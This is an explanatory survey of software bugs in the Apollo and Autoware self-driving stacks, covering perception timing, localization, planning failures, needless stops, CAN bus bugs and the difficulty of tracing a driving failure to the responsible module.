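Tracking links detections over time, so that the stack recognizes a car 20 metres away as the one that was 21.5 metres away a moment ago. The tracker needs accurate timestamps to calculate speeds. An object that moves 1.5 metres in 0.1 seconds travels at 15 metres per second. If the measured interval is wrong by 0.05 seconds, the tracker calculates 10 or 30 metres per second instead.

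Trackers can also fail when they receive data that their code wasn't written to handle. In *Obstacle Avoidance in Autoware 1.12*, a user describes a tracker that listened on one channel while the detector published on another. The user tried two ways of connecting them, but the tracker kept crashing because it tried to read the third item of a two-item list.

If a camera image and a lidar scan come from different moments, a moving car can appear in two places, and sensor fusion may list it as two cars. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) catalogues several software problems that could cause such a mismatch: lost data packets, frames in the wrong order, and radar processing so slow that the list of targets is out of date.

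### Matching the lidar scan to the map

According to ROS Index's *autoware_ndt_scan_matcher*, Autoware uses a Kalman filter to combine the lidar matcher's results with the car's measured motion, and the matcher starts its search from the filter's latest estimate. If that estimate is several metres off, the matcher may start beside the wrong pillar in a car park and settle on a false match, which then goes back into the filter.

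To keep out bad matches, the filter compares each new position with the one it predicted, as ROS Index's *autoware_ekf_localizer* explains. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes uncertainty into account. For a single coordinate, the formula is:

distance = |measured position − predicted position| / standard deviation

If the standard deviation is 0.2 metres, a match 1 metre from the prediction is 5 standard deviations away, and a filter with a limit of 3 would ignore it. This helps if the match is wrong, but if the prediction is wrong, the filter rejects the measurement that could correct it. A bug that makes the standard deviation too small can therefore cause a localization failure even if the matcher and the filter's formulas are correct.

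The filter also has to allow for the time that matching takes, because the car keeps moving in the meantime.

Many mistakes in these programs have little to do with geometry. In Autoware's September 2026 release, developers fixed a faulty condition in the filter's push_pose function, which handles incoming position measurements. While reorganizing the matcher for the same release, a developer made the loaded map grow without limit, then corrected the mistake in the same pull request. The pull request's title mentions only the reorganization, so a search for bug keywords in titles would miss the fix.

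The matcher must also handle new scans, map updates and requests for a starting position, sometimes at once. According to TIER IV's *ndt scan matcher*, several of these tasks take turns to avoid a segmentation fault, a crash caused by a program accessing memory it is not allowed to use. Otherwise, one task might replace the map while another is still reading it.

A segmentation fault also stopped an Autoware program that builds lidar maps. In *ndt_mapping cause "Segmentation fault"*, a user's debugger showed a list of data fields with more than 15 billion entries. The list normally has only a few, such as three coordinates and an intensity. Either the program's memory was corrupted or the debugger misread it.

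### Calibration and drivers

Sensor calibration establishes where each sensor sits on the car and which way it points. An error of one degree shifts the measured position of an object 40 metres away by 0.7 metres. Garcia and colleagues found 22 calibration bugs, 11 in each project. Six were logic errors, and only one had a driving symptom. Other code can partly hide a calibration error. For example, Autoware's position filter estimates and corrects errors in a sensor's mounting angle.

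Drivers, the programs that communicate with the hardware, had 18 bugs, 15 of them in Autoware. None caused a crash or a driving symptom. They included four build errors, four bugs that affected displays, three that affected reading or writing data, and three logic errors.

Sensor software can also leave out information that developers need later. For *OctoSense* (2026), a robot perception project, researchers needed to know when the lidar's clock had synchronized with the other sensors. They wrote a ROS 2 program that queries the lidar's status and publishes it so that the recording includes it. Without this status, a developer could not easily tell which early timestamps in the recording to trust.

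### A traffic-light bug

Autoware can get the colour of a traffic light from its cameras or from an external system, such as a transmitter at the junction. According to the Autoware Foundation's *autoware_traffic_light_arbiter*, the program that merges the two for the planner treats a camera signal as valid for 1 second and an external signal for 5 seconds by default.

The traffic-light bug that Chen and colleagues labelled "environmental adaptability" appears to come from this program, since the code uses a setting with the same name, perception_time_tolerance. If a new message arrived too long after the latest camera message, the code deleted the external signals instead of the outdated camera signals. The developers changed one line:

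```
Before:  latest_external_msg_.signals.clear();
After:   latest_perception_msg_.signals.clear();
```

Suppose the camera reports a green light and then stops sending messages. After 1.2 seconds, the external system reports red:

| | Camera signal | External signal | Colour sent to the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old code | Green, 1.2 seconds old | Deleted | Green |
| Corrected code | Deleted | Red, new | Red |

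With the old code, the car could drive into the junction on red, or wait at a green light if the colours were reversed. The program would handle each later external message the same way, so it could keep using the outdated colour until the camera messages resumed. Chen and colleagues do not report whether any car did this.

The bug has no effect when camera messages arrive on time, so ordinary test drives are unlikely to reveal it. A monitor that checks only the timing of messages to the planner would also miss it.

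The current program has an optional check, off by default, that outputs "unknown" unless both sources report the same colour. With the check on, both the old and the corrected code would output "unknown" in this example. That is safer than a false green, but it would keep a test from detecting the bug.

### When detection is too slow

A correct detection can still arrive too late to be useful. *ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025) measured how long Apollo and Autoware take to detect obstacles. It replayed recorded drives from Boston and Singapore through Apollo 7.0 and ran Autoware in a simulator, using a computer with an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card.

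In Apollo, lidar detection took 116 milliseconds on average, camera detection took 8 and fusion took 4. The recordings contain 20 lidar scans per second, which leaves 50 milliseconds for each. When Apollo finishes a scan, it moves on to the newest one and discards any others that arrived in the meantime. It discarded 52.7% of the scans this way. The fast camera detection did not help because Apollo's fusion waits for the lidar.

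Both stacks normally expect 10 scans per second, which leaves 100 milliseconds for each. Detection takes longer when there are more objects. A straight line fitted to the Apollo measurements gives:

delay in milliseconds ≈ 101 + 0.79 × number of detected objects

Ten objects thus take about 109 milliseconds and 50 objects about 140. A car does not travel far during the delay, only 1.6 metres in 116 milliseconds at 50 kilometres per hour. Lost scans are a bigger problem. A detector that needs 110 milliseconds per scan completes about nine per second and loses one in eleven.

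For Autoware, Pham and colleagues report an average detection time of 128 milliseconds and a loss of 6.8% of scans. These figures are inconsistent at 10 scans per second, because a detector that needs 128 milliseconds per scan would lose at least 22% of them. They took the time from a channel called cyclic_time_ms. If this is the interval between results, as the name suggests, it includes time spent waiting for the next scan, and the detector is faster than the average implies.

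The researchers then changed the recorded scans to see what slows detection down. Detectors often propose several overlapping boxes for one object, then compare pairs of boxes to remove duplicates. Going from 100 boxes to 200 raises the number of pairs from 4,950 to 19,900, so extra boxes can add a lot of time. The researchers ran two detection networks outside the full stacks: PointPillars, which Apollo uses, and CenterPoint, which Autoware uses.

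| Change to the scans | PointPillars, average delay | CenterPoint, average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Random points added beside objects | Up to 6.2 ms longer | Up to 3.9 ms longer |
| More objects added | 0.4 ms shorter | 11.5 ms longer |

Adding objects raised CenterPoint's estimated loss to 16.25% of scans. The losses had little effect on a separate program that predicts the paths of other road users. The added noise increased the average error in their predicted final positions by at most 0.34 metres. At most two consecutive scans were missing, so the program still had enough earlier positions to make its predictions.

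The effect was much greater in a simulated drive with the whole Autoware stack. The car had to travel 60 metres and change lanes among eight other vehicles, which took it 30 seconds. When the researchers added four vehicles, the car stopped and never set off again, even when it could have changed lanes safely. The share of scans that took longer than 100 milliseconds had risen from 13.8% to 23%. Pham and colleagues explain the failure as follows:

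1. The detector lost more scans, so some objects went undetected for over a second, and the tracker treated them as gone.
2. When the objects reappeared, the tracker treated them as new, without any past positions.
3. The prediction program therefore calculated poor paths for them.
4. The differences between predicted and detected positions made the planner recalculate its route so often that the car froze.

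The first step in this explanation is weak. At 10 scans per second, an object must be missing from about ten scans in a row before the tracker drops it. If each scan had an independent 23% chance of being lost, the chance of losing any given ten scans in a row would be less than one in a million. The losses may have come in clusters, for instance while the computer was overloaded, but the paper gives no figures on this. The four extra vehicles also made the lane change harder. Running the same traffic with a faster detector would have separated this effect from that of the lost scans.

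Slow processing becomes dangerous when the gaps between results last longer than the tracker and the planner can tolerate, so a single slow scan is not necessarily a failure. The limit depends on the computer as well as the code, and newer versions of both stacks may perform differently.

This kind of failure can occur even if every line of code does what its programmer intended, so bug studies may miss it. Improvements to real-time data processing make up only 1.2% of the repair purposes that Chen and colleagues recorded.

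### More crashes, fewer driving symptoms

Perception and localization bugs in the 2020 study look very different from planning bugs:

| Module | Bugs | Share with a crash | Share with a driving symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 83 | 24% | 14% |
| Localization | 57 | 19% | 23% |
| Planning | 135 | 6% | 67% |

The localization figure may be too high, because 8 of the 13 driving symptoms are wrong positions, which might be visible only on the car's map. The other five concern speed or the trajectory.

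The higher crash rates are plausible because these modules copy large amounts of sensor data, run tasks in parallel and rely on graphics processors and outside libraries. The user reports of crashes fit this explanation, but there are too few to establish which causes are most common. Garcia and colleagues do not break down root causes by module, so their published tables cannot be used to identify the most common causes either.

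The low share of driving symptoms is harder to explain. Errors in perception and localization may show up later, in the planner's decisions. The frozen car and the false green light show how this could happen. But this cannot explain the counts by itself, because Garcia and colleagues recorded the faulty module and the symptom separately. A perception bug that made the car brake for no reason should appear as a perception bug with a stopping symptom. The 140 bugs in the two modules include no stopping or turning symptoms, and only 11 symptoms that concern lane position, speed or the trajectory.

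The downstream explanation works only if nobody recorded the link between the bug and the car's behaviour. Developers often test perception on recordings, so they may report a missing bounding box rather than the car's failure to stop. They may also fix the planner instead of perception, as in the example of the cyclist with a width of zero.

The 20 symptom categories also include none specifically for objects that the detector misses or falsely reports, since obstacle handling refers to objects the stack has already detected. Some bugs that cause these errors may be among perception's 8 logic errors or its 10 bugs with unreported symptoms. Even if all 18 affected driving, the share of perception bugs that do so would rise only to 36%, far below planning's 67%.

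Differences between the projects explain another part of the gap. Driving symptoms are much more common overall in Apollo, which has 93 of the 135 planning bugs, than in Autoware, which has 100 of the 140 perception and localization bugs. If the bugs in each module had driving symptoms at their project's average rate, 25% of perception bugs, 20% of localization bugs and 33% of planning bugs would have them. Crashes make up about a tenth of the bugs in both projects, so the mix of projects does not explain them.

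Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the modules' roles. Planning decides how the car moves, so a mistake there is likely to show up in the driving. In perception, 39 of the 83 bugs either crashed the software or prevented it from building or installing, compared with 12 of the 135 in planning.

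## Bugs in prediction, planning and control

Prediction, planning and control turn the list of detected objects into steering, throttle and brake commands. Garcia and colleagues (2020) found 147 bugs in these three modules, 135 of them in planning. They found another 14 in the CAN bus module.

### From a driving situation to a trajectory

Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SafePlanner*, describe the planner in Apollo 7.0. It distinguishes 14 driving situations, such as following a lane, turning right at a traffic light and making an emergency stop. The planner repeats the following steps as long as the car is driving:

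1. It selects the situation that fits the car's position, its destination, the nearby signs and lights, and any command from the operator.
2. It selects a stage within that situation. A right turn at a traffic light has three stages: stopping at the line, creeping into the junction and driving through.
3. The stage runs a chain of tasks. Some tasks are deciders, which settle questions such as where to stop. Others are optimizers, which improve the path and speed.
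4. The planner sends the resulting trajectory to control.

Apollo's planner stops the car by placing a virtual wall across the lane, rather than by setting the car's speed to zero. Later tasks treat the wall as an obstacle. The planner uses these walls for traffic lights and stop signs as well as for real obstacles. When the car is allowed to go, the planner has to remove or ignore the wall.

Bugs can enter at any of these steps. In a right turn at a traffic light, for example, they could have the following effects:

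| Mistake | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Wrong guard (the condition that decides whether a piece of code runs) | The planner skips the stopping stage although the light is red |
| Stale state | The planner keeps a record of a pedestrian who has already left, and the car goes on waiting |
| Bad stop point | The virtual wall is three metres past the line, and the car stops on the crosswalk |
| Missed special case | A van has broken down in the junction, and no stage allows the car to drive around it |

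### What developers repaired

| | Prediction | Planning | Control | CAN bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 7 | 93 | 4 | 10 |
| Autoware | 1 | 42 | 0 | 4 |
| *Total bugs in 2020* | *8* | *135* | *4* | *14* |
| Speed | 1 | 29 | 2 | 1 |
| Trajectory | 5 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane position | 1 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Stopping | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Turning | 0 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Traffic lights and obstacle handling | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
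| *All driving symptoms* | *7* | *90* | *3* | *3* |
| Logic errors | 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Crashes | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Other or unreported | 0 | 25 | 0 | 8 |

Planning bugs accounted for 90 of the 140 driving symptoms in the whole sample, including 14 of the 15 stopping problems and 29 of the 42 speed problems. But only one of the seven traffic-light bugs was in planning, while five were in perception.

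Path planning was also the most common purpose of repairs in the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues. It accounted for 22.9% of repairs overall, 27.3% in Autoware and 9.2% in Apollo.

About half of the planning fixes (51.0%) were in the behaviour path planner, which works out the path for manoeuvres such as lane changes. Another 18.5% were in the behaviour velocity planner, which adjusts the speed to traffic rules and road features, and 5.5% were in a program that smooths changes of speed. All three are Autoware components, so these figures are weak evidence about Apollo.

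Chen and colleagues also counted what developers changed. The most common changes to planning concerned these functions:

| Function | Changes |
|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 98 |
| Stopping and parking | 88 |
| Speed | 76 |
| Lane-change rules | 60 |
| Turning | 23 |
| Planning the start of a drive | 22 |
| Planning the approach to the destination | 22 |
| Drivable area | 20 |

Avoidance also ranks first in a separate count of the affected algorithms, with 82 fixes, but parking and stopping has only 25. The two counts probably differ because many algorithms have to stop the car. For example, a fix to where the car waits at an intersection could count as a change to stopping but belong to an intersection algorithm. Developers should therefore test stopping in many situations, not just parking.

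### Complexity, attention and code size

Planning could have the most bugs because it is the hardest part to write, gets the most attention from developers, or has the most code.

Code size is the easiest explanation to test, but neither study gives the size of each component. If planning made up 27% of the code in 2019, its 27% share of the bugs would be unremarkable. Garcia and colleagues report only each project's total size, about 345,000 lines for Apollo and 179,000 for Autoware.

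Autoware's share of path-planning repairs is three times as high as Apollo's. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because Autoware's planning module has more code and more components. They don't give the number of lines, and the difference in components, 51 in Autoware and 50 in Apollo, is too small to explain the gap.

There is better evidence that the share of planning bugs depends on where developers direct their attention. In 2020, planning accounted for 38% of the bugs in Apollo and 16% of those in Autoware. In 2025, Autoware had the larger share of path-planning repairs. Path planning did not become easy in one project and hard in the other, so the reversal probably reflects what the developers were working on. Chen and colleagues also report that Autoware's maintainers accepted more contributions from outside developers, while Apollo's tended to merge the work of Baidu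 employees.

The comparison has weaknesses. The first pair of figures covers all bugs in the planning module, while the second covers only repairs with a particular purpose. Autoware's developers also rewrote their software between the two studies, and new code usually contains more undiscovered bugs than code that has been in use for years. The amount of new planning code may therefore matter more than the total amount.

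Complexity is still a plausible reason for many of the bugs. Kim and colleagues found 80 possible transitions between situations in Apollo's planner, including those in which the situation stays the same. At each transition, the planner has to keep some information and discard the rest. Other road users add many more combinations. Programmers can check a formula for braking distance against a textbook, but they have no complete list of the cases in which a car should drive around a parked van.

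Complexity and attention can also reinforce each other, since developers have good reason to spend time on code that keeps causing trouble. The published bug counts cannot separate the effects of complexity and attention, and they do not support the conclusion that planning code is more error-prone per line than perception code.

### A speed condition and a stop point

Garcia and colleagues illustrate planning bugs with a condition from Apollo that combines three tests. The first test is:

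```
init_trajectory_point_.v() < qp_spline_path_config_.uturn_speed_limit()
```

The first test requires the car's speed at the start of the new trajectory to be below a limit for U-turns. The second excludes lane changes. The third requires a positive weight for the reference line, which the planned path should roughly follow. The code after them runs only if all three tests succeed, and it appears, from the names, to pull the path towards the reference line.

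Garcia and colleagues print only one version of the condition and do not explain what was wrong or what the developers changed. Such a guard could cause trouble if the car's speed crosses the limit during a manoeuvre. For example, if the limit is 5 metres per second and the car starts a U-turn at 4.9 but reaches 5.1 halfway through, the first test fails and the optimizer starts calculating the path by a different rule. A mistake in units would have a larger effect. If someone entered a limit of 10 kilometres per hour as "10" and the program read it as metres per second, the special treatment would apply up to 36 kilometres per hour.

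The second example is the repair of a call to Autoware's overwriteStopPoint function. Developers moved the call forward and, according to Chen and colleagues, also changed the source of the stop point and how the program assembled the trajectory.

The order of these steps can affect where the car stops. Suppose a trajectory has 100 points, one metre apart, and the car must stop at point 30. The program then removes the first five points because the car has already passed them, so the stop point becomes point 25. If the function still uses 30, the car stops five metres too late. Calling the function before removing the points would prevent this. Chen and colleagues do not report how far off the real stop points were.

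They label this repair an improvement to path planning, although the developers may only have passed the right data to the right function. Some other repairs in this category may be similar. The 22.9% therefore shows how often repairs improved the planned path, not how often the planning method itself was wrong.

### Hazardous behaviour in Apollo's planner

The bug studies include only planning failures that somebody reported and fixed. SafePlanner, a tool by Kim and colleagues, looks for other failures by running Apollo 7.0 in a simulator.

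The researchers could test 30 of the 80 transitions. The simulator's map lacked information for some others, such as parking and yield signs, and several more would have required changes to Apollo's settings. They combined the 30 transitions with 32 ways one other vehicle could behave, such as cutting in while braking. After leaving out combinations that did not fit, they had 712 starting scenarios.

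SafePlanner then used a genetic algorithm to vary the other vehicle's position, movement and initial speed. It scored each test by the distance between the vehicles, the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane. Under its three oracles, a test failed if the car hit something, stood still for too long or did not complete its mission (reaching a destination, stopping in an emergency or pulling over).

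The car failed 520 of the 20,635 tests. Kim and colleagues traced the failures to 15 causes, 14 of them previously unknown. The table groups these causes by what the car was trying to do.

| Failure | Causes | Failed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop or pull-over not completed | 4 | 157 |
| Failed turn, or stuck at an intersection | 3 | 141 |
| Collision or standstill while passing an obstacle | 2 | 91 |
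| Stuck at a stop sign | 2 | 73 |
| Stuck behind another vehicle | 1 | 30 |
| Collision with a vehicle that cut in or had stopped | 2 | 22 |
| Destination not reached for other reasons | 1 | 6 |

At most 113 of the failures (22%) were collisions. A test that checked only for collisions would have missed the rest, including failed emergency stops that did not end in a crash.

In one case, the car got stuck at a stop sign because the planner had lost information. The car was supposed to change lanes and then turn right, but the lane change failed. Apollo calculated a new route, deleted its planning history and selected the driving situation again. By then the front of the car had crossed the stop line, so the planner chose lane following instead of the stop-sign situation. Only the stop-sign code could tell the planner to ignore the virtual wall in front of the car, and that code no longer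 ran, so the car stayed there permanently. This happened in 48 tests.

Another 50 failures involved a distance check. Apollo allows a change to a neighbouring lane only if the two lane centres are close enough together:

maximum distance = half the width of the first lane + half the width of the second lane + 0.3 metres

Both lanes were 3.5 metres wide, so the limit was 3.8 metres. The measured distance was 3.88 metres, 8 centimetres over the limit, so Apollo rejected the lane change without telling the driver. The car then could not reach the lane it needed for its destination.

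Kim and colleagues call this partly a configuration error, but the map may also be wrong. If two 3.5-metre-wide lanes are directly next to each other, their centres should be 3.5 metres apart, not 3.88. A larger margin would let the car change lanes, but correcting the map might be the better fix.

Perception contributed to another failure, in which the car hit a stopped vehicle that Apollo had not detected reliably until it was about 20 metres away. The planner still had enough time to prevent the collision, because full braking, at 6 metres per second squared, would have stopped the car in about 6.5 metres. However, the optimizer limited the braking to keep the ride comfortable. A developer could improve either the detection or the braking. Only two tests failed in this way.

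The planner could also leave the car stuck. Apollo forbids lane changes near intersections, which is sensible in normal traffic, but it means the car waits indefinitely behind a vehicle that has broken down there. Apollo's documentation describes rerouting as the solution, though the researchers found no working code for it.

The researchers patched four of the 15 causes, including the stop-sign and lane-distance problems, and saw no side effects in later tests. They considered the optimization errors riskier to repair, because a change that helps in one situation can make the car drive worse in another. These failures do not yet meet the bug studies' definition of a bug, because the researchers, not Apollo's developers, wrote the patches.

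The tool searched for difficult situations, so the 520 failures are not an estimate of how often Apollo would fail on the road. The tests also included only one other vehicle, travelling in the same direction, so they could not reveal problems with oncoming traffic or pedestrians. Even within this scope, some code never ran. For example, the car never entered the creeping stage of a right turn because it always moved too fast after stopping. The tests covered 63% of the decision outcomes in the code the researchers chose to measure.

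### Needless stops

A test can detect a collision automatically, but deciding whether a stop was necessary is harder. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) uses rules called planning invariants to decide this. Each rule specifies a driving situation, the objects that may be present, and what the car must still do. For example, if all stationary objects are outside the lane, a car following the lane must not stop for them.

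Their tool, PlanFuzz, tests the planner separately from the rest of the stack:

1. The researchers record the planner's inputs during 40 simulated drives in eight situations, such as changing lanes and crossing an intersection.
2. PlanFuzz adds objects such as boxes, bicycles, pedestrians and vehicles. If a box sticks out into the lane, the tool moves it to the nearest position outside.
3. It gives the planner the exact position and size of each object, so perception errors cannot cause the stop.
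4. It measures how close the planner came to stopping or giving up, and uses the most promising cases for the next round.

The last step relies on the numbers inside the code. Suppose the planner stops the car if the free space is narrower than the car, which is 2.11 metres wide. The car drives on with either 2.5 or 2.2 metres of free space, so someone watching would see no difference, but PlanFuzz can calculate from the numbers that the second case is closer to a stop.

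Wan and colleagues tested Apollo 3.0 and 5.0 and the older, ROS 1 version of Autoware. They found nine cases in which the planner stops or gives up needlessly:

| Stack | What the car is doing | What disturbs it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Following a lane | Objects just outside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Changing lanes | A vehicle behind it, close to the lane line | It never changes lanes |
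| Apollo | Passing a blocked spot in the next lane | A vehicle or object in front of the one blocking the road | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Passing a blocked spot in the next lane | An object beside the road | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Crossing at a traffic light | A pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Crossing at a traffic light | A pedestrian leaving the intersection | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
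| Apollo | Crossing at a stop sign | A bicycle parked off the road | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Objects outside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Vehicles moving in other lanes | Emergency stop |

The first case comes from a simple calculation. Apollo keeps 0.4 metres between the car and any stationary object, including objects outside the lane. If there is a box at each edge of a lane 2.7 metres wide, the remaining space is:

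2.7 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 1.9 metres

The remaining space is less than the car's width of 2.11 metres, so the planner treats an empty lane as blocked. With boxes right at the lane's edges, this happens in any lane narrower than 2.91 metres. Autoware's margin was 1.2 metres, so boxes more than 80 centimetres outside a 2.7-metre lane could stop the car. When the researchers tried this in a simulator with the complete stack, the car stopped about 10 metres before the boxes and was still there half an hour later.

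At a stop sign, Apollo lists the vehicles that arrived before it and lets them go first. The planner accepted objects too far from the road, so it could add a parked bicycle to the list. The car then waited indefinitely because the bicycle never left.

How many of the nine cases are bugs is debatable. The researchers attribute one to a coding mistake in a check of whether something blocks the sensors' view. Most of the others come from cautious margins or rules that worked as written. The margins also have a purpose. In the parked van example, a 40-centimetre margin would just make up for the 40-centimetre localization error. Without it, the car might avoid a needless stop but scrape a door. Letting the car pass slowly when space is tight would probably be better.

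Wan and colleagues treat the cases as security vulnerabilities because an attacker could stop a car with two cardboard boxes. The same thing could happen by accident when residents put out their rubbish. A stopped car can block a fire station or cause a rear-end collision, even though it may be safer than a moving one. They also mention a Waymo robotaxi that got stuck for more than 10 minutes because of traffic cones that did not block its way. They suspect the planner was at fault because the car's screen showed the surroundings correctly, but Waymo gave no official explanation.

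PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a case again from a suitable starting point, while a general-purpose testing tool found none of the nine cases in 24 hours. PlanFuzz is fast because it runs only the planner, but for the same reason it cannot find failures that depend on late detections or on how the car responds to commands. SafePlanner runs the whole stack and can find some of those failures.

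All seven Apollo cases were in both tested versions and still in version 6.0, so developers had either missed them or decided not to change them over several releases. This is one reason why counting only repaired bugs can underestimate the number of stopping bugs.

### Why prediction and control had so few bugs

The 2020 study includes eight bugs in prediction and four in control. Although these numbers are small, seven of the prediction bugs and three of the control bugs had driving symptoms, so mistakes in these modules are not necessarily harmless.

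For control, part of the explanation may be that the task is narrower. A controller calculates commands from a given trajectory, using methods engineers have used for decades, such as PID control. It does not have to decide who goes first at an intersection. The closed loop can also hide small mistakes, because a controller that steers slightly too little steers more in the next cycle.

The count of control bugs may also be low because the line between planning and control is unclear. Autoware had no control bugs in 2020, but a bug that made steering unstable at the end of a route could easily have looked like one. The fix changed the planned turning rate, so the bug fits planning better. Both projects also sort their code into directories by module, and a program that follows a path could be in either the planning or the control directory.

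In the 2025 study, Chen and colleagues linked 36 fixes to control and actuation, compared with 286 for planning and navigation. Only 18 of the 36 concerned the control of the car's motion. The other 18 were in programs that decide on commands, such as when to use the turn signals, and these fixes could also count as planning.

The number of prediction bugs is harder to explain by the module's size. Apollo's prediction module later had more than 29,000 lines of code, although it may have been smaller in 2019. The difference in bug counts between Apollo and Autoware is easier to explain because Autoware's current architecture has no separate prediction module, and its older version may also have spread prediction across other modules.

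A wrong prediction is also difficult to recognize as a bug. If the stack predicts a 70% chance that a cyclist will go straight and the cyclist turns left, the prediction may still have been reasonable. Developers can improve predictions by retraining the neural network, without correcting any code. People may also look for the problem in the planner first, as they could have with Apollo's failed overtake.

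Prediction remained a small category of bugs in 2025, though the total depends on the counting method. Chen and colleagues linked 15 fixes to prediction algorithms and counted 30 changes to obstacle prediction, both far below the figures for planning.

### The CAN bus and openpilot

The CAN bus module is the last software that a command passes through before it reaches the vehicle. Six of its 14 bugs were in actuation, which handles steering, throttle and brake commands. Another six were in message monitoring, and two were in general communication. Actuation bugs caused all three driving symptoms, two in turning and one in speed. Monitoring bugs caused the two crashes and one hang.

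A mistake in the code that converts control commands into vehicle messages can make the car deviate from a correct trajectory. If a vehicle reads the steering angle in tenths of a degree and the module sends whole degrees, a command for 20 degrees turns the wheel by only 2. Every car model has its own message format, so a stack that supports many models needs much more of this code.

The driver-assistance system openpilot, from comma.ai, steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver remains responsible and has to pay attention. At the end of 2021 it worked with more than 120 car models. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) summarizes a study of 235 openpilot bugs from GitHub and the chat service Discord, which divided them into five groups: the neural network, planning and control, the interface to the car, other hardware, and the user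 interface.

| Share of bugs | openpilot | Apollo and Autoware in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Interface to the car | 31.48% | 3% |
| Planning and control | 25.95% | 28% |

These shares correspond to 74 and 61 openpilot bugs. The categories do not match exactly, and the summary does not mention a group for build or documentation errors. If such errors are excluded, planning and control account for 36% of the bugs in Apollo and Autoware, but the CAN bus still accounts for only 3%.

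The most likely reason for the difference is that openpilot supports more cars. A user who installs it in an untested version of a car may be the first to find that the car's steering messages differ. Apollo and Autoware usually run on a few vehicles that engineers have prepared. If they supported as many models as openpilot does, the CAN bus module would probably have a much larger share of their bugs.

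## Tracing a driving failure to the responsible module

If a self-driving car hits the vehicle in front, perception may have missed the vehicle, prediction may not have expected it to brake, planning may have left too little room, or control may have braked too late. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) points out that any of these mistakes can produce the same collision. Separate teams often write the modules, so developers need to know which module is responsible before they can decide who should look for the bug.

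### Why ordinary debugging struggles

When a program crashes, it usually leaves an error message showing where it stopped. A wrong turn produces no such message because every program keeps running normally.

There is also a lot of data to search. Most Apollo modules run at least 10 times per second, so each produces 1,200 or more outputs in a two-minute simulated drive. A single planning output can contain over a thousand numbers. The test gives only one pass-or-fail result for the whole drive, so it does not show which output was wrong.

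A module's wrong output may not have caused the failure. If a detector briefly misses a car 100 metres away, the tracker may fill the gap and the self-driving car may drive just as it would have otherwise. To trace the failure to a module, a developer has to show that correcting the module's output would have prevented it.

Tracing a failure to one module can be difficult even with detailed records. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to Wan and colleagues' summary of the official investigation, the car detected her 5.2 seconds before the collision but classified her as a stationary vehicle, and later as an unknown stationary object. Each time the classification changed, the car discarded her earlier positions, so it predicted her path wrongly. It recognized the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the collision. Someone who saw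 only the wrong prediction could blame the prediction code, the classification errors behind it, or a planner that could not handle people crossing outside a crosswalk.

In ordinary software, developers can narrow the search by comparing which lines of code run in passing and failing tests. A well-known method, Tarantula, gives each line a suspicion score:

suspicion = share of failing tests that run the line / (share of failing tests that run it + share of passing tests that run it)

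A line that runs only in failing tests scores 1, and a line that runs equally often in both scores 0.5. Suppose a planner misjudges the gap beside parked vans, and a developer has 10 failing and 40 passing drives:

| Code | Failing drives that run it | Passing drives that run it | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the lidar | 10 of 10 | 40 of 40 | 0.50 |
| Checking the gap beside obstacles (contains the bug) | 10 of 10 | 40 of 40 | 0.50 |
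| Parking | 1 of 10 | 12 of 40 | 0.25 |
| Planning a U-turn | 2 of 10 | 2 of 40 | 0.80 |

The faulty gap check scores no higher than the lidar code, because both run in every drive. The U-turn code looks most suspicious only because two of the failing drives happened to include a U-turn.

The comparison works better for a single run of one module. Ziwen Wan also led the work on PlanFuzz, the tool that found needless stops in Apollo. In a case study of one of those stops, his team compared a planning run that stopped for two objects outside the lane with a similar run that did not stop. Of about 400,000 lines of code, 53 ran only in the faulty run, including the check of whether the car fits through the gap. With just one run of each kind, all 53 lines score 1, so the score cannot rank them. The method also works only if the developer already knows which planning run was wrong.

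Shaw and colleagues describe another traditional method, in which a developer goes through a tree of function calls and judges whether each result is correct. They expect a driving system's tree to be too large for this.

### Why the same test can pass and then fail

Debugging is even harder when a failure does not recur on every run. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated drive in which Apollo had to pass a stationary car while another car waited at a red light. In 16 of 20 attempts, Apollo stopped behind the waiting car. In the other four, it pulled up beside the waiting car, turned left from a lane meant for going straight, and hit that car.

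The developers of Apollo and Autoware confirmed that their planners are deterministic, so differences between repeated drives must come from the planners' input, which varies with the timing of messages. A planner uses the latest message it has received from each of the other modules. If a position message arrives a few milliseconds later than in the previous drive, the planner may use an older position and choose a slightly different path. That path affects the planner's later input, so a small difference can grow into a large one.

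When a failure occurs in only some drives, a developer can easily mistake an ineffective change for a repair. If a collision occurs in 20% of drives and the developer changes an unrelated line, there is still a 33% chance that the next five drives will all be free of collisions. It takes 14 drives to bring that chance below 5%.

Huai and colleagues used eight existing test generators to create 6,158 scenarios for Apollo, 658 of which ended in a collision. They then reran these 658 scenarios in nine rounds. Each round reproduced between 564 and 598 of the collisions, but only 471 (72%) occurred in all nine.

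Their remedy, DeFT, turns a simulated drive into repeatable tests of the planner:

1. An ordinary recorder stores the messages that the modules exchange during the drive.
2. For each trajectory in the recording, DeFT estimates when the planner began its calculation and which messages it had received by then. It usually picks the newest message of each type.
3. DeFT gives these messages to the planner again, in their original order, without running the other modules.
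4. It compares the new trajectories with the recorded ones to check that it has chosen the right messages.
5. If a planned trajectory leads to the collision, DeFT uses it as a test. The test fails for as long as the planner produces that trajectory.

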